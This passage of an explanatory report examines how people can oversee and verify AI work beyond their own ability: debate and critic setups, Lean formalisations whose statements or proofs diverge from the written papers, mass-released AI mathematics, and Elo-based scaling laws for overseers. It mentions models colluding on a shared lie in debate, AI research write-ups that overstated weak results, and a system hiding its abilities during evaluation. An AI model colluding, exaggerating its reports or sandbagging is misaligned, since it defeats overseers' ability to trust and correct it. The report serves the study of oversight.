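Rewarding both copies whenever they seem honest would make this worse. Irving and colleagues point out that the models could then get more reward by agreeing on the same lie. Longer discussion can also reduce independence. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) analyses a different method, in which several models discuss a question and then vote, with no judge. Over successive rounds, the models respond to increasingly similar text, so their answers become more alike and the vote reflects fewer independent opinions.

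A critic from another developer may share fewer errors with the solver, though leading models still have many in common. The critic also has to keep up as the solver learns. Kenton and colleagues found that critics kept fixed during training gave no better results than having no critic. Training a separate critic alongside the solver would double the memory needed for the models' weights, and if both started from the same weights, they would still miss the same errors at first.

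## Checking work that people could not have done

In 2026, AI systems produced theorems, calculations and studies that few people, and sometimes nobody, could have produced. How well people could check this work depended more on whether it came with a formal proof or a definite number than on how difficult it was.

### A theorem about fluids and its two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof as a written paper and as Lean code.

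Lean accepted the code, which establishes the theorem but not that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem instead of checking the faulty one.

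Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. At one point, the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The code also bounds the effect of pressure with a different formula from the paper's, derived by a different argument.

None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say it is. The paper's *m* + 4 looks sufficient, because it leaves a sum over a two-dimensional grid whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of the distance, and such a sum converges. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't rely on the Lean verification and has to check the written argument.

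They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do. This result concerns the worst cases, so comparing one paper with one piece of code may still be manageable. When they told GPT-6 Astra which part of the paper worried them, it found the first mismatch in less than three and a half minutes. It also identified the page and the lines of code, so people could check the finding without trusting the model.

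It is unclear how much work the formalisation took. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, a company's blog post, reports that it took 17 hours and compares this with an old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. The older figure is one person's working time, while thousands of AI agents may have worked during the 17 hours, so the comparison is a poor measure of the work involved.

### Proofs too long to read, and statements too

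Lean can check a proof that nobody reads, but someone still has to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A version that forgets to exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, as in the earlier bank example. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about ten results that OpenAI released in August, points out that such an error causes no visible failure, because the theorem proved is true even though it is about the wrong thing.

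Checking a theorem's formal statement can be far less work than checking its proof. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the paper containing the proof runs to 199 pages but the formal statement takes nine lines. Those lines use the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which leaves little room for misleading definitions.

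Other statements are long because the definitions they need aren't in Mathlib yet. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, including those of all the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem.

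That is good evidence against some errors. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. But a definition that admitted too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove, so Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't rule out that error.

Running the check can also require more computing power than a reviewer has. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked the Xena author to look at it. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check finished only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. A fully independent reviewer would need to find such a machine elsewhere.

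### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, chosen from about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined both the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena, while about 45% of all the manuscripts did.

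The three withdrawals add very little to the case for trusting the formalised results, because one error caused all three, and a single manuscript picked at random would have had a 55% chance of lacking Lean code anyway. The main reason to trust the formalised results is the way Lean checks them. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

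By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors was probably higher, because people had had only four days to read them.

Manuscripts that depend on one another are harder to check. One gives a 62-page proof that no program can always tell whether an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader could therefore find all 62 pages correct and still not be sure that the theorem is true.

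A manuscript with Lean code doesn't necessarily have a formal proof of its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Xena points out that OpenAI had never claimed the code proved more. If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a different manuscript, only about 35% of the 722 manuscripts have code that states the main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

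OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI tried about 11 problems for every one on which it reported progress. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with reported progress, not counting the time mathematicians need to read the results. Willison (2026) noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per result but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

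### Proofs that experts had to read

In early 2026, checking AI mathematics still required someone able to follow it. First Proof was a set of ten research problems from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. OpenAI's model attempted all ten, and the company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, because each problem needed a complete argument in a specialised field.

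At least five of the ten proofs were reportedly correct. Someone without access to experts would have had ten professional-looking proofs, up to half of them wrong, and no good way to tell which. The people who set the questions also had their own proofs to compare with, which reviewers won't have for open problems.

According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's system translates a problem into Lean and proves it there. Mathematicians write the explanation after the formal proof, rather than before it. Journal reviewers no longer have to find every gap in the proof themselves, but they still have to check that the system translated the problem correctly and that the explanation matches the formal proof.

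### Physics problems with errors in the answer key

A physics calculation usually ends in a number or a formula, which is easier to compare than a written proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. One is to work out how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The researchers asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, so they didn't need a language model to decide whether two formulas were equal.

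GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Each agent tried each problem only once, so the three-problem difference may be partly luck.

At first, Astra seemed to have made several more errors. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If the researchers had treated the experts' answers as final, they would have marked correct work as wrong and left the experts' mistakes uncorrected.

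Disagreement prompted this second look, so it could not catch a mistake that an expert and the model shared. Such mistakes are possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

Always siding with the model would also be a mistake. Suppose that experts are wrong 8% of the time and the model 2%, independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the model is right about 80% of the time, so someone who always sided with it would be wrong in about one dispute in five and would never find out which ones.

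A dispute has to end with something both sides can examine, such as a faulty step. In one problem, the model GLM 5.3 took formulas from a published paper about a five-dimensional universe and used them for a four-dimensional one. It doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a program finds that step, because both sides can then check it. Two of the 50 potential disputes had no faulty step to find, because the questions did not fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one answer to those questions.

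### Research without an answer key

Some research produces neither a proof nor a number that anyone knew in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a better way of training AI systems and compared the results with a method that people had found. The models' methods fell far short of the human one, and their write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

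Anyone could measure the improvement by training a system with the new method and testing it. But that takes another expensive experiment, and a busy reader is likely to rely on the write-up. The human method also gave Epoch AI something to compare with. Without it, a reader might have been pleased with a small improvement without knowing how much better the result could have been.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' studies.

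The original authors knew the questions well, but they were also comparing the agents' work with their own. The physics experts were in a similar position and were wrong several times, but a corrected calculation could settle the matter in their case. When reviewers reject a study for asking an uninteresting question or drawing too broad a conclusion, there may be no single step that settles whether they are right. Two studies are also too few to show how often agents fail at such work.

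### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that the lower-rated side wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

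With a gap of 400 points, the weaker side wins 1 game in 11.

Each model had a rating for its general ability and separate ratings for how well it played each side of an oversight game. The four games were a debate, a search for a back door hidden in a program, a war game, and Mafia, in which players try to identify the liars among them. A model's rating in a game stayed flat while the model was too weak to play properly, rose steadily with its general rating, and levelled off once the model had mastered the game. The chance of successful oversight therefore depended on the game as well as on the gap in general rating between the overseer and the model it oversaw.

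If one overseer is too weak, a chain of overseers might do better. People could check a slightly stronger model, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Whether the chain helps depends on how much easier it is to oversee than to get past the overseer. In the simplified example below, that advantage is worth either nothing or 400 points at each step, the steps are equal, and they succeed or fail independently:

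| Steps in the chain | Gap of 400, no advantage | Gap of 400, advantage of 400 | Gap of 800, advantage of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 33% |

Every extra step makes things worse unless there is an advantage, in which case the best number of steps grows with the gap. The best chain for a gap of 800 still fails two times out of three.

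Engels and colleagues estimated that, in their games, chains of overseers facing a system 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for a back door and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems. These figures come from games played by older models, so the general pattern is more useful than the percentages. If a system hid its abilities while people rated it, the gap would look smaller than it is.

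Later work suggests that a general rating may be the wrong thing to measure. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues described earlier, the pairings where debate helped were those in which the critic had an advantage in checking that particular task.

The model also doesn't describe exact checks well. Multiplication and Lean's kernel have no general ability that could be rated, yet they can check the work of a far more capable system. A stronger system may be better at finding bugs in the kernel, but developers can fix those, while there is no such simple fix for a judge who can't follow an argument.

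### Whether hard work can be divided into checkable parts

Some researchers expect to keep control of work beyond their own ability by dividing it into parts that they, or simple programs, can check. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares a mathematician to a program manager. The mathematician sets out the structure of a project, and people around the world fill in the pieces. They don't need to know or trust each other, because Lean checks each contribution.

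The mathematics of 2026 supports this view. Nobody has to understand 13 million lines of code at once to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bastounis and colleagues could compare the written Navier–Stokes proof with its code one estimate at a time, which helped to show where the two differ. The same approach works for many calculations in physics, where a wrong formula or sign has a definite location.

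Others reply that somebody has to choose the goal, the statement and the parts, and that recomputation cannot make these choices. Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists make a version of this argument about mathematics in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They support a large formalisation project but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They expect that doing it badly would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage.

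Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the statement proved is the one mathematicians most wanted. In the manuscript on Lech's conjecture, the Lean code proves a corollary, but mathematicians had been waiting since 1960 for a proof of the conjecture itself.

Lean also cannot check whether a proof gives proper credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), experts said that two of OpenAI's ten August results used earlier ideas without acknowledging them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which is separate from whether they credit earlier work.

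In physics, Chandra and colleagues point out that a definite calculation appears only late in a project, after someone has found a question worth asking and a way to turn it into mathematics. In their experience, agents that invent new problems focus too much on details people find uninteresting and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. They say that this comes from their own experience and conversations, and that they can't quantify it.

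Dividing up the work can still help when it requires judgment, because some judgments can be tested too. A researcher who doubts a formal definition can try to prove simple facts that ought to follow from it. A sporadic group has a known number of elements, for instance, so a definition that gave a different number would be wrong. Epoch AI's experiment tested whether a promising training idea worked, and it exposed the exaggeration in the write-ups. But somebody first had to think of these tests and decide what a good result would look like.

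Human judgment isn't a perfect alternative either. The physics experts were good at choosing problems, but they made mistakes in their solutions and left two questions unclear by omitting conventions. An AI system might have caught these omissions before the test began if someone had asked it to look for more than one reading of each question.

The disagreement is therefore about how much people will still have to judge. They had to judge nine lines of a very long proof for the theorem about the zeta function, and thousands of lines for the classification of finite simple groups. An error in those lines could make the rest of the check irrelevant, but a few experts can at least read them. Nobody has shown how to reduce the judgment to anything so small for the two studies that their original authors rejected.
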